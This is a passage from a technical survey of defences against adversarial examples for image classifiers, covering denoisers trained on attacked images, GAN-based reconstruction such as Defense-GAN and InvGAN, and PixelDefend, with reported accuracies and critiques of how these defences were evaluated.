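Matsumura and colleagues also tried an attack that lowers the anomaly score while raising the classification loss. The defense's success rate rose to 54.37%, which they take as evidence that the detector forces the attacker to compromise. That may be partly true, but an attacker can ignore the detector and hold the rate to 30.28%. They also don't mention averaging over the VAE's random codes when computing gradients, so a more careful attack might well lower the success rate.

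## Denoisers trained on pairs of attacked and clean images

A defender who expects certain attacks can show the reconstruction model what to remove. The defender picks a classifier $f$ and an attack such as FGSM or PGD, computes an attacked version $x' = x + \delta$ of each training image $x$, and trains $g$ to turn $x'$ back into $x$:

$$\min_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,x')}\,\|g(x') - x\|^2.$$

Gu and Rigazio had already trained one of their autoencoders this way in 2014. As with random noise, the best possible $g$ returns the average of the clean images that could lie behind its input:

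$$g^*(x') = \mathbb{E}[x \mid x'] = x' - \mathbb{E}[\delta \mid x'].$$

A denoiser trained on pairs of attacked and clean images subtracts the perturbation that the training attacks would, on average, have added. A denoiser that has seen only clean images and random noise learns what clean images look like, but one trained on pairs also learns what the perturbations look like. FGSM, for example, moves nearly every pixel up or down by exactly $\epsilon$, which gives the picture a texture that natural photographs don't have. A network can learn to recognise and remove that texture.

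However, the average covers only the attacks in the training set. Those attacks also target $f$ alone, so training never includes a perturbation aimed at the combination $f(g(\cdot))$, though some later denoisers are trained against attacks on the whole pipeline. In *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks using Convolutional Auto-Encoders*, Mandal (2023) trained a plain autoencoder on pairs and raised accuracy on MNIST digits under FGSM from 26.5% to 92.1% against an oblivious attacker. Mandal concedes that the model assumes one type of attack at one budget.

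### A small residual perturbation can still fool the classifier

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, extended the method from digits to ImageNet, where they used it to protect the Inception v3 classifier. They made seven attacked versions of each of 30,000 photographs, using FGSM and its iterated form against three classifiers. The limit on how much any pixel could change ranged from 1 to 16 brightness levels out of 255.

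An ordinary autoencoder's short code loses fine detail, so Liao and colleagues used a U-Net, which has extra connections that carry the encoder's output at each resolution straight to the decoder layer of the same resolution. Their network also doesn't draw the picture. It estimates the perturbation, $d\hat{x}$, and subtracts it from the input:

$$\hat{x} = x' - d\hat{x}.$$

If the network outputs zero, the image passes through unchanged, so the network doesn't have to learn to copy the image. They first trained it with an ordinary pixel loss, $\|x - \hat{x}\|_1$.

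The result was odd. On images attacked with a budget of 16, the U-Net cut the average pixel distance from the clean image by 62%, from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but accuracy went from 14.4% to 13.8%. A plain autoencoder left the images more than twice as far from the originals, at 0.0360, and yet the classifier got 36.7% of them right. (The plain autoencoder was no bargain, since it cut accuracy on clean images from 76.7% to 58.3%. With the U-Net, clean accuracy was 75.3%.)

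To find out why, Liao and colleagues measured the disturbance inside the classifier. If $f_l(x)$ is the output of layer $l$, the relative disturbance that a changed image $x_p$ causes there is

$$E_l(x_p, x) = \frac{\|f_l(x_p) - f_l(x)\|}{\|f_l(x)\|}.$$

They averaged this over 30 images attacked with a budget of 16. At the pixel level, the U-Net had removed most of the perturbation. The remainder grew from layer to layer, and by the top layer it was close to the level in untreated attacked images and much larger than in images with random noise. They call this error amplification.

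Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, tested the effect of removing part of a perturbation without using a denoiser. They knew the exact perturbation on each image, so they could delete a chosen share of it without otherwise changing the image. They attacked an undefended ImageNet classifier that was 79% accurate on clean images. Under FGSM with a budget of 8/255, deleting a random half of the perturbation barely changed accuracy, and deleting 80% raised it only from 11% to 17%.

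The addition argument of Goodfellow and colleagues makes this less surprising. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. If a fifth of them keep their harmful change, a weighted sum with weights of equal size $m$ still shifts by about $30{,}000\,\epsilon m$. Random changes to all the values would typically shift it by about $390\,\epsilon m$. A deep network is more than one weighted sum, but the comparison shows how an imperfect denoiser can remove most of the perturbation and still give almost no protection.

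Niu and colleagues also split PGD perturbations into one band of coarse detail and three of fine detail. With a budget of 8/255, accuracy was at most 2% when they removed any single band, and 70% when they removed the coarse band and two of the fine ones. So on photographs the harmful part isn't confined to fine detail, although Gu and Rigazio had concluded from digits that it was.

### Comparing features instead of pixels

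Liao and colleagues' remedy was to measure the error where it does the damage. Their high-level representation guided denoiser, or HGD, is the same U-Net with a different loss:

$$L = \|f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x)\|_1.$$

During training, the reconstructed image and the clean image both pass through the classifier, whose weights stay fixed, and the loss compares their outputs at layer $l$. Liao and colleagues tried this with two layers, the last convolutional layer, which holds a detailed description of the image, and the raw class scores. Neither version needs labels. A third version instead trains the denoiser on the classifier's ordinary loss with the true label. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, with attack budgets in brightness levels out of 255. "Ensemble adversarial training" refers to a version of Inception v3 that its developers trained on attacks against several models.

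| Defence | Clean | Attacks on Inception v3, budget 4 | Attacks on Inception v3, budget 16 | Attacks on Inception v4, budget 4 | Attacks on Inception v4, budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| U-Net, pixel loss | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| U-Net, convolutional features | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| U-Net, class scores | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |
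| U-Net, true labels | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 74.5% | 71.1% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 72.4% | 62.0% |

Changing the loss raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points on the attacks against Inception v3. Liao and colleagues call these attacks white-box, but note that they are "oblivious" under Carlini and Wagner's definition. The attacks on Inception v4 are weaker still, because the attacker didn't have the defended classifier.

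Liao and colleagues compared the true perturbation with what each network subtracted from the attacked image. The pixel-trained network removed only part of the perturbation. HGD, trained on class scores, subtracted more than the whole perturbation and added a good deal of noise, so its output was farther from the clean image than the attacked image had been. They describe HGD as an "anti-adversarial transformer", which changes the image in whatever way helps the classifier. For this kind of defence, pixel reconstruction error is a poor guide to accuracy.

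A version of HGD won the defence competition at the 2017 NIPS conference, against 106 other teams. It used four classifiers, each with its own denoiser, and scored 0.953 on the attacks competitors submitted, compared with 0.924 for the runner-up. Attackers who took the denoiser into account later defeated HGD.

Sivamani (2019), in *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness*, took the features from a separate network, VGG-16, instead of the classifier being protected. The loss is the sum of the squared pixel error and the squared feature differences at three VGG-16 layers. Against an attacker unaware of the defence, this did slightly worse than HGD, with 83.0% compared with 83.3% on MNIST under PGD, and 38.5% compared with 42.2% on CIFAR-10. (Sivamani lists identical undefended accuracies for the two datasets, so one pair is probably a mistake.) Sivamani argues that the additional network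 makes the defence hard to attack end to end, but VGG-16 is used only in training. At test time, the attacker can differentiate through both the autoencoder and the classifier that follows it.

### Adding a discriminator

Pixel loss also tends to blur the picture, because it rewards averaging the possible clean images. A GAN's discriminator can penalise blur because real images don't have it.

Shen, Jin and colleagues (2017), in *APE-GAN*, trained a GAN whose generator receives an attacked image in place of random numbers. The discriminator $D$ learns to tell clean images from the generator's reconstructions. For each attacked image, the generator minimises

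$$0.7\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(x, g(x')\big) + 0.3\,\big[1 - \log D(g(x'))\big].$$

The first term keeps the output close to the original, and the second falls as the discriminator assigns the output a higher probability of being clean. Because discriminators tend to learn faster than generators, Shen and colleagues updated the generator twice for every update of the discriminator.

Shen and colleagues trained APE-GAN only on FGSM attacks and attacked only the classifier. Under FGSM, APE-GAN cut the error rate from 96.3% to 2.8% on MNIST, from 77.8% to 26.4% on CIFAR-10, and from 72.9% to 40.1% on ImageNet. On clean images it added at most 1.1 percentage points of error. Shen and colleagues give no results for a generator trained without the discriminator, so it isn't clear how much the discriminator contributes. The discriminator checks only that the output looks clean, not that it belongs to the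 right class. Attackers who knew about APE-GAN later defeated it, as happened with HGD.

Later GAN denoisers mostly follow pix2pix, a general method for translating one kind of image into another, such as satellite photographs into maps. Its generator is a U-Net, and its discriminator judges small patches separately, which tells the generator where the picture looks wrong. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Generalizability of Image-to-Image Translation for Enhanced Adversarial Defense*, added residual blocks to both networks. A residual block outputs its input plus a learned correction, $F(x) + x$, so it can easily leave parts of the picture alone. The generator's loss combines all three kinds of comparison:

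$$L = L_{\mathrm{GAN}} + 100\,\|x - g(x')\|_1 + L_{\mathrm{features}},$$

where the last term compares features from VGG-19, another separate network.

On ImageNet, this raised the accuracy of Inception v3 from 2.4% to 69.8% under PGD, and from 0.5% to 70.4% under AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks that includes improved versions of PGD. Accuracy on clean images fell from 76.8% to 76.1%. Without the residual blocks, accuracy under PGD was only 58.9%. Zhang and colleagues also varied PGD from 10 to 100 steps, and accuracy hardly changed. They take this as a sign of robustness, but the attacks again targeted the classifier alone, so the result doesn't show how the defence would do against an attacker who knows about it.

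Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier was more accurate on images that FGSM had attacked and the defence had cleaned (94.6%) than on clean images (89.6%). They don't explain this surprising result. A possible cause is label leaking, which Liao and colleagues mention. When an attacker computes FGSM from the true label, the perturbation contains information about that label, and a denoiser trained on such images could learn to use it. If so, accuracy would fall against an attack that used the classifier's own prediction instead.

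Shen and colleagues found that rounding pixels to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file seriously weakened the attacks, and Zhang and colleagues found that saving and reloading images raised accuracy. Both groups therefore had to keep their attacked images as unrounded numbers. These findings show that some of the attacks the denoisers removed were already fragile.

A different group, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2026), apply the approach to medicine in *Purifying medical images with generative adversarial networks*. Their AdvPurify-GAN cleans medical images before a network makes a diagnosis. They report that it compares well with adversarial training and other purification methods under standard attacks. Such attacks usually target the classifier without the purifier. If these did, the result would apply only to an oblivious attacker.

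### Defense-VAE and the cost of searching

Li and Ji (2018), in *Defense-VAE*, made a small change to the variational autoencoder. The encoder receives the attacked image, but the decoder has to produce the clean one:

$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x')}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x')\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

For each clean image they made 12 attacked versions, using FGSM, a randomised FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack at four settings each.

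Defense-VAE's clearest advantage, like PuVAE's, is speed. Defense-GAN's search takes $L$ gradient steps from each of $R$ random starting points, so its running time grows with $L \times R$. Defense-VAE gets its code from a single pass through the encoder. On 1,000 Fashion-MNIST images it took 9 seconds, while Defense-GAN took 442 seconds at its recommended settings and 1,720 when Li and Ji doubled both $L$ and $R$. But a single pass is also much easier to differentiate than a long search, which helps an attacker who knows the defense.

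Defense-VAE was more accurate than Defense-GAN in some tests and less accurate in others. Against attackers who knew only the classifier, it averaged 94.9% on MNIST and 79.2% on Fashion-MNIST, slightly below Defense-GAN's 97.4% and 82.6%. It scored higher on both only when Li and Ji trained the classifier and the VAE together, which gave 97.6% and 86.3% but required changing the classifier. When the attacker computed FGSM on a substitute classifier, Defense-VAE averaged 76.8% on Fashion-MNIST, well above Defense-GAN's 49.1%. Neither defence did well on CIFAR-10, where Defense-VAE averaged 44.3% and Defense-GAN 41.0% with the original classifiers, though the FGSM budget there was 0.3, about ten times the usual one.

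### What happens to clean images under different losses

Ho and Vasconcelos (2022), in *DISCO*, got good results with pixel loss, despite the problems with it that HGD had shown, by making the task smaller. They argue that an attacked image already has the right overall content, so the defence needs no model of whole images and can correct each pixel using its surroundings. An encoder computes 64 features for every pixel. A small network then takes the features from a 3 by 3 neighbourhood and predicts the clean colour of the middle pixel. They trained the 1.6-million-parameter model on 50,000 pairs made with PGD, using an L1 pixel loss.

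On CIFAR-10, DISCO scored 89.3% on clean images and 85.6% under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, compared with 66.6% under AutoAttack for an adversarially trained network. The comparison favours DISCO because AutoAttack had full access to the adversarially trained network but attacked only the classifier behind DISCO. When Ho and Vasconcelos used BPDA so that the attack accounted for DISCO, accuracy fell to about 47%. *PuriDefense (2024)* extends the design to defend against attackers who can only query the system, using several purifiers, each trained on different attacks.

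Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, compared several losses on CIFAR-10. Their method, MAEP, hides half the small patches in each attacked image during training and has the network produce the whole clean image from the rest. At test time it hides nothing. The attacker ran AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255 and didn't know about the defence.

| What the loss compares | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
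|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.78% | 0% |
| Reconstructed attacked image with clean image (DISCO) | 89.26% | 85.33% |
| The same, plus reconstructed clean image with clean image | 94.74% | 82.73% |
| Reconstructed clean image with clean image, plus the two reconstructions with each other | 94.75% | 0.85% |
| Reconstructed clean image with clean image, plus the two latent codes with each other | 94.64% | 38.16% |
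| Hidden patches first, then fine-tuning on pairs | 92.85% | 61.46% |
| MAEP | 92.30% | 88.73% |

DISCO's loss never includes a clean input, and Chen and Lu explain what this costs. A clean image and its attacked version are almost identical, so $g$ makes nearly the same correction to both:

$$g(x) - x \approx g(x') - x' \approx -\delta.$$

The network therefore subtracts a perturbation from clean images even though they contain none. When Chen and Lu directly subtracted PGD perturbations from clean images, an undefended classifier got 89.94% of the results right, close to DISCO's clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, DISCO was even more accurate on attacked images (76.9%) than on clean ones (69.8%). Adding clean inputs to the loss removes nearly all of the drop in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and lowers accuracy under attack by less than three points.

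The cause of the collapse to 0.85% is uncertain. A network that copies its input satisfies the first part of that loss perfectly and incurs only a small penalty on the second, because the perturbation is small. But if $g$ leaves clean images unchanged, comparing the two reconstructions is the same as comparing the reconstructed attacked image with the clean one. The loss then differs from the one in the row above only in how much weight it gives this comparison. The failure may therefore come from the weighting or from how training went. DISCO and MAEP also use different networks as well as different losses.

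### Attacks, classifiers and images that were not in the training set

A denoiser that learns the look of particular attacks may fail on others. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained each denoiser on a single attack and tried it on attacks it hadn't seen. The table gives Inception v3's accuracy on ImageNet. None of the denoisers was trained on DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary. All the attacks targeted the classifier without a denoiser.

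| Attack at test time | No defence | Trained on FGSM | Trained on PGD | Trained on Carlini-Wagner | Trained on AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 25.8% | 69.2% | 68.3% | 65.6% | 64.5% |
| PGD | 2.4% | 71.4% | 71.1% | 71.2% | 68.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0% | 67.4% | 66.9% | 70.1% | 66.0% |
| DeepFool | 0.4% | 70.3% | 73.8% | 72.7% | 72.1% |
| AutoAttack | 0.5% | 54.6% | 27.8% | 61.9% | 70.8% |

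Most of the protection carries over to other attacks, except AutoAttack. The model trained on PGD did worst against AutoAttack, at 27.8%, even though AutoAttack includes variants of PGD, so training on one attack evidently doesn't guarantee protection against similar ones.

Defense-VAE had a similar gap. Li and Ji trained it on the two kinds of FGSM and tested it on the Carlini-Wagner attack. Accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was between 31% and 44%, depending on the classifier, compared with 74% to 87% when the training set included that attack. Adding DeepFool to the training set recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. Li and Ji attributed this to the similar patterns that DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner produce, so the defender still needed to train on an attack similar to the one used against it.

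The attack's budget and norm also affect how well a denoiser works. Shen and colleagues trained APE-GAN on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, where its error under FGSM was 2.8%. At 0.4, the error was 21.0%. Its error was 1.5% under the L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, but 27.0% under the version that changes as few pixels as possible. That version makes a few large changes, which look very different from the faint texture on which APE-GAN had trained.

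Denoisers transfer more easily between classifiers. Liao and colleagues put an HGD trained with Inception v3 in front of a ResNet, a different kind of network, and tested it on attacks computed for Inception v3 with a budget of 16. The ResNet's accuracy was 38.4% undefended, 71.7% with that denoiser and 72.9% with one trained for the ResNet. Zhang and colleagues attacked the new classifiers directly and found more variation. With their denoiser for Inception v3, one new classifier scored 69–76%, depending on the attack, but another scored only 40–54%. The second classifier was less accurate to start with, at 66.9% on clean images.

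The content of the training images seems to matter least. HGD trained on 750 ImageNet classes raised accuracy on the other 250 from 15.3% to 65.7%, again with a budget of 16 and an oblivious attacker. Chen and Lu trained MAEP only on CIFAR-10's small images, then used it on full-sized ImageNet images. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255 and no knowledge of the defence, accuracy was 70.6%, compared with 73.9% for MAEP trained on ImageNet. This makes a denoiser easy to reuse. The results also suggest that much of what the network learns concerns the perturbations rather than the images. An attacker who knows the network can choose a different kind of perturbation.

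## Searching a GAN for the nearest image it can produce

A denoiser trained on attacked images may fail when an attacker switches to another kind of perturbation. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) proposed a defence that needs only clean images for training. The defender searches a GAN's possible outputs for the image most similar to the one received, and the classifier labels that image instead. If the generator produces only clean-looking images, none of them should contain the attacker's pattern.

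### How the search works

The defender first trains a Wasserstein GAN on the classifier's training images, without their labels. Its discriminator outputs an unrestricted score instead of a probability, and training compares the average scores of real and generated images:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[D(G(z))\big].$$

Limiting how sharply $D$ can change keeps the scores from growing without bound. Samangouei and colleagues chose this version because it trains more stably.

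After training, the generator stays fixed. For each incoming image $x$, the defender wants the code $z$ that minimises $\|G(z) - x\|_2^2$. No formula gives the answer, so Defense-GAN approximates it:

1. Draw $R$ random codes.
2. From each code, take $L$ steps of gradient descent, $z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta\, \nabla_z \|G(z_t) - x\|_2^2$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
3. Keep the code $z^*$ with the lowest error and classify $G(z^*)$.

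The usual settings are $L = 200$ and $R = 10$. Each step takes one forward pass through the generator to make an image and one backward pass to work out how to change the code. Reconstructing one image therefore takes about 2,000 passes in each direction, while an autoencoder needs one forward pass. The table gives the average search time in seconds for an MNIST or Fashion-MNIST image on one graphics processor.

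| Random starts | $L = 10$ | $L = 25$ | $L = 50$ | $L = 100$ | $L = 200$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.043 | 0.070 | 0.137 | 0.273 | 0.543 |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.067 | 0.131 | 0.261 | 0.510 |
| 5 | 0.043 | 0.070 | 0.136 | 0.270 | 0.535 |
| 10 | 0.051 | 0.086 | 0.170 | 0.338 | 0.675 |
| 20 | 0.060 | 0.105 | 0.209 | 0.414 | 0.825 |

The steps must run one after another, but the processor can run the starts in parallel. At $L = 200$, ten starts took only about a quarter longer than one. In Li and Ji's speed test on 1,000 images, however, doubling $R$ alone doubled the time, perhaps because the large batch already used the processor's full capacity.

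### Why the nearest generated image should be clean

Samangouei and colleagues start from the ideal case, in which generated and real images have the same distribution. They cite a result for networks that have enough capacity and whose training converges to that ideal:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\min_z \|G_t(z) - x\|_2\Big] \to 0$$

as the number of training steps $t$ grows. Clean images would then come through almost unchanged, and the classifier wouldn't need retraining.

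They have no such theorem for attacked images. They hypothesise that the search will reduce the perturbation because the perturbation follows a different distribution from the training images. In *The Robust Manifold Defense*, Ilyas, Jalal and colleagues (2017) base the same hope on the data manifold assumption. Under this assumption, the manifold has few dimensions, while perturbations can point in any of pixel space's many directions.

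A simplified case shows how much this could help. Suppose that near $x$ the generator's range is a flat $k$-dimensional plane through $x$ in an $n$-dimensional pixel space. The point on the plane nearest to $x + \delta$ is $x + P\delta$, where $P\delta$ is the part of the perturbation that lies along the plane. If $\delta$ points in a random direction, $P\delta$ has on average $k/n$ of the squared length of $\delta$. With $k = 100$ and $n = 784$, the search would keep about 13% of the squared length, or 36% of the length. But an attacker who knows the plane can choose a $\delta$ that lies entirely along it, and the search then keeps the whole perturbation.

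### Where the argument can fail

Real GANs fall well short of the ideal. Lin, Samangouei and colleagues (2019), in *Invert and Defend*, put Defense-GAN in front of a CIFAR-10 classifier, and accuracy on clean images fell from 95% to 44%. Accuracy was 43% or 44% under attacks on the classifier alone. The search had removed the effect of the perturbations, but also much of what the classifier needed to recognize the images.

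Longer training can't fix every mismatch. In *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, Jang, Jha and Jha (2019) consider data in which each class forms a separate region. A GAN usually draws its codes from a single bell curve, so the likely codes form one connected region. A continuous generator turns these into a connected set of images, so some of the images fall in the gaps between classes. For example, as the code moves smoothly from one that gives a 3 to one that gives an 8, the generator has to produce shapes that are neither.

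Jang and colleagues make this precise for codes drawn from a mixture of $n_Z$ bell curves and data with $n_X$ separate islands. If $n_Z < n_X$ and the islands are far enough apart compared with the noise in the data, then for some density threshold $\lambda^*$ there is an image where the generator's density is at least $\lambda^*$ but the real data's density is below it. A search can end on such an image. The theorem is a reason to use at least as many bell curves as islands. It is less clear how much this matters for digits, since a badly written 7 can shade into a 1 without a gap.

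The search can also miss the best image in the range. The error has many local minima as a function of $z$, so a search that starts near a 3 may settle on the best available 3 when the picture shows an 8. Restarts help a great deal. In one MNIST test with $L = 100$, accuracy on clean images rose from 70% with a single start to 98% with ten.

Even a successful search can return an image of the wrong class, because it minimises pixel error, and two images can be close in pixels but belong to different classes. Lin and colleagues compared the search on CIFAR-10 with an encoder trained to guess the code in one pass. After 200 steps, the search's reconstructions had a mean squared error of 0.03, and the classifier labelled 44% of them correctly. The encoder's reconstructions had a higher error, 0.10, but the classifier labelled 59% of them correctly. Running 200 search steps from the encoder's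 guess lowered the error to 0.08 and left accuracy at 59%.

### The reported results

Defense-GAN's results looked strong at the time. Samangouei and colleagues tested four classifiers on MNIST under FGSM with a budget of 0.3, and the defence raised accuracy from between 2.2% and 33.1% to between 95.6% and 98.9%. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, accuracy with the defence was at least 91.6%. In a test of gender classification on small photographs of faces, FGSM reduced one classifier's accuracy from 96.5% to 8.7%, and the defence restored it to 92.6%.

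The table compares these results for classifier A, one of the four, with two other tests. In the first, the attacker lacks the classifier's weights and computes FGSM on a substitute network trained to imitate the classifier's answers. The second is a rerun by Lin and colleagues, a group that includes two of the three people who developed Defense-GAN.

| FGSM, budget 0.3 | MNIST, no defence | MNIST, Defense-GAN | Fashion-MNIST, no defence | Fashion-MNIST, Defense-GAN |
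|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, attacker has classifier A | 21.7% | 98.8% | 10.2% | 87.9% |
| 2018, attacker has only a substitute for A | 63.4% | 93.1% | 51.3% | 58.6% |
| 2019 rerun, attacker has the classifier | 18% | 83% | 6% | 34% |

On clean images, classifier A had an accuracy of 99.7% on MNIST and 93.4% on Fashion-MNIST without the defence.

An attacker with only a substitute model knows less, and did much less damage to the undefended classifier but more to the defended system. This suggests that the better-informed attack was poorly designed for beating the defence. Lin and colleagues write that earlier tests either left out attacks on the whole system or failed to make them work. Their own FGSM figures for Defense-GAN are also far lower, at 34% on Fashion-MNIST compared with 87.9% in the earlier tests, even though they attacked only the classifier. Their classifier and settings may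 have differed, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

### Why 200 steps looked like a barrier

Samangouei and colleagues argued that the search itself would stop attacks that use gradients. To attack the whole system, an attacker needs to know how the final code changes when the pixels of $x$ change. Differentiating one step of the search gives

$$\frac{\partial z_{t+1}}{\partial x} = (I - \eta H_t)\,\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x} + 2\eta J_t^{\top},$$

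where $J_t$ holds the derivatives of the generator's output with respect to the code, and $H_t$ the second derivatives of the squared error with respect to the code. The attacker has to unroll the loop, which means applying this rule 200 times and keeping track of every intermediate code. Samangouei and colleagues considered this "increasingly prohibitive" as $L$ grows.

As evidence, they report that classifier A's accuracy under FGSM was 94.7% with 25 steps and 98.8% with 200. But 25 steps also give poorer reconstructions. In another of their MNIST tests, with a different classifier, accuracy on clean images was 92.7% with 25 steps and 98.6% with 200. So the lower accuracy under attack with 25 steps may have had little to do with easier gradients.

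The argument also concerns only how hard an attack is to compute, and doesn't show that adversarial examples are absent. An attacker may even be able to avoid that difficulty. If the search converges to a minimum, the rule above converges to $\partial z^*/\partial x = 2H^{-1}J^{\top}$, which an attacker can compute from the final code alone. An attacker can also use an approximate gradient or search directly among the generator's own images. Attackers later defeated Defense-GAN without unrolling the loop.

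### Rejecting images that the generator can't match

Like MagNet, Defense-GAN can also use the reconstruction error to detect attacks. It flags an image as attacked when

$$\|G(z^*) - x\|_2^2 \geq \theta$$

for some threshold $\theta$. In tests with FGSM, Samangouei and colleagues found that this worked well when the search was thorough, but not when the budget was very small.

Small attack budgets are a problem because they barely raise the reconstruction error. If every pixel changes by 0.3 and the generator can't reproduce any of the change, the mean squared error rises by about 0.09. A change of 8/255 adds only about 0.001, or 0.004 if pixel values run from −1 to 1. On CIFAR-10, Lin and colleagues measured an error of 0.03 ± 0.02 for clean images, so the attack's contribution is too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between images.

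Lin and colleagues therefore measure the distance inside the classifier. Their score is $\|\Phi(x) - \Phi(G(z^*))\|$, where $\Phi$ is the classifier without its last layer. They report the chance that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one; guessing at random would give 0.5. For Defense-GAN under FGSM, this chance was 0.99 on MNIST at a budget of 0.3 but 0.65 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. For an attack on CIFAR-10 that took the reconstruction into account, it was 0.45.

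They argue that detection and cleaning complement each other, because large perturbations are easy to detect and small ones are easy to remove. That holds for the attacks they tried on MNIST. An attacker who knows about both defenses could look for a perturbation of intermediate size, where MagNet also performed worst.

### Invert-and-Classify

Ilyas and colleagues published nearly the same method in December 2017 under the name Invert-and-Classify. Their version runs one long search, with thousands of steps, and rejects the image if the nearest generated one is too far away. They also checked whether the range of the generator is a safe place to end up. They looked for two codes, $z$ and $z'$, that give similar images but very different answers from the classifier:

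$$\max_{z,\,z'} \; \|f(G(z)) - f(G(z'))\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|G(z) - G(z')\|_2^2 \leq \eta^2.$$

A small change within the generator's range can change the classifier's label. Using a face generator and a gender classifier, researchers looked for pairs of generated images whose pixels differed by no more than about two brightness levels out of 255 on average. Of the pairs that close, 57% received different labels. The generator can therefore produce adversarial examples itself, and even a perfect search would return them unchanged.

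Not all of these pairs show a clear mistake by the classifier. Many of the faces had features of both genders, and people couldn't label them with confidence either. Ilyas and colleagues object that the classifier gave nearly certain answers for such faces and that tiny changes reversed them. When they passed the images through the full defence, the answers differed less drastically, because the search didn't return to exactly the same codes. They didn't want to base security on this imprecision, so they retrained the classifier on the pairs.

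The method needs a good generator, which they didn't have for ImageNet. There they used a deep image prior, a convolutional network with random, untrained weights. The defender fixes the code $z$ and adjusts the network's weights $\phi$ until its output resembles the picture:

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \|x - G_\phi(z)\|_2.$$

This works because such a network reproduces natural structure sooner than fine noise. The defender has to stop early because, with enough steps, the network reproduces the perturbation too. The right time to stop depends on the strength of the attack. On a classifier with 1,000 possible labels, accuracy under iterated FGSM was between 30% and 50%. The defense reduced accuracy on clean images from 71% to between 35% and 50%.

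### Training an encoder to find the code

The search starts from scratch for every picture, although an encoder could learn to predict the code. Lin and colleagues call their version InvGAN. Its encoder $I$ trains without any real images. The generator provides as many examples as needed, each with a known code, and the encoder learns to recover $z$ from $G(z)$. Training on real images would cause trouble, because the generator can't produce many of them and forcing a match leads to blurry results. The training loss is

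$$100\,\max\big(\|G(z) - G(I(G(z)))\|,\, \eta\big) + \|z - I(G(z))\| + L_{\mathrm{GAN}}.$$

The first term stops rewarding pixel accuracy once the two images are within a distance $\eta$ of each other. The last term keeps the reconstructions sharp by using a discriminator to compare them with the generator's ordinary output.

At test time, the search begins at $I(x)$ instead of at ten random codes. This raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from Defense-GAN's 44% to 66%, and accuracy under FGSM at 8/255 from 43% to 60%. Under FGSM at 0.3, it did slightly worse than Defense-GAN, with 78% versus 83% on MNIST and 28% versus 34% on Fashion-MNIST, possibly because the encoder was never trained on heavily perturbed images and the search has no other starting points to try if the encoder gives a bad one.

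InvGAN's speed advantage over Defense-GAN depends on whether one counts iterations or running time. Lin and colleagues count iterations by multiplying the number of steps by the number of starts, and by that count InvGAN needs far fewer than Defense-GAN to reach the same clean accuracy on Fashion-MNIST. But they ran InvGAN for 1,000 steps in the tests under attack. At the speeds that Samangouei and colleagues measured, 1,000 steps from one start would take about 2.7 seconds for a digit, four times as long as 200 steps from ten starts in parallel.

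Dropping the search would save much more computation. The encoder alone did as well on clean CIFAR-10 images as the encoder followed by 200 search steps. Lin and colleagues kept the steps for security, since an attacker can easily differentiate through an encoder. But they also showed that an attacker can use gradients computed through $f(G(I(x)))$ to attack the version with the search, so publishing a fast encoder may help the attacker. Defense-VAE had already omitted the search, and more recent defences, such as the one by Zhang and colleagues, also use a single trained network to reduce computation.

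### PixelDefend: a more probable image nearby

A GAN can produce images, but it doesn't give the probability of a particular one. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, used a PixelCNN, a network that does. It works through the image row by row and predicts each colour value $x_i$ from the values before it:

$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}).$$

For every value it gives a probability to each of the 256 brightness levels, and the product is the probability of the whole image.

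Song and colleagues trained a PixelCNN on clean CIFAR-10 images and found that it gave attacked images systematically lower probabilities than clean ones, even when the attack was limited to 8/255. They turned this into a test that compares an image with the $N$ training images. If $T$ of those are no more probable than the new image, its p-value is $(T+1)/(N+1)$. With 50,000 training images, an image that is more probable than only 499 of them has a p-value of about 0.01. But an improbable image isn't necessarily adversarial, because random changes of the same size also lowered the probability, and the classifier still got 87% of those images right.

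PixelDefend looks for the most probable image $x^*$ within a small box around the one received:

$$\max_{x^*} \; p(x^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x^* - x\|_\infty \leq \epsilon_{\text{defend}}.$$

Song and colleagues couldn't solve this exactly, and a standard gradient method usually made the image less probable. They used a greedy procedure instead. It goes through the colour values in order and replaces each with the most probable level allowed, given the values already chosen. On CIFAR-10 the box extends 16 levels in each direction, so a value of 100 can become anything from 84 to 116. Each image has 3,072 values to process in sequence, and a fast implementation of PixelDefend cleaned 3.6 images a second.

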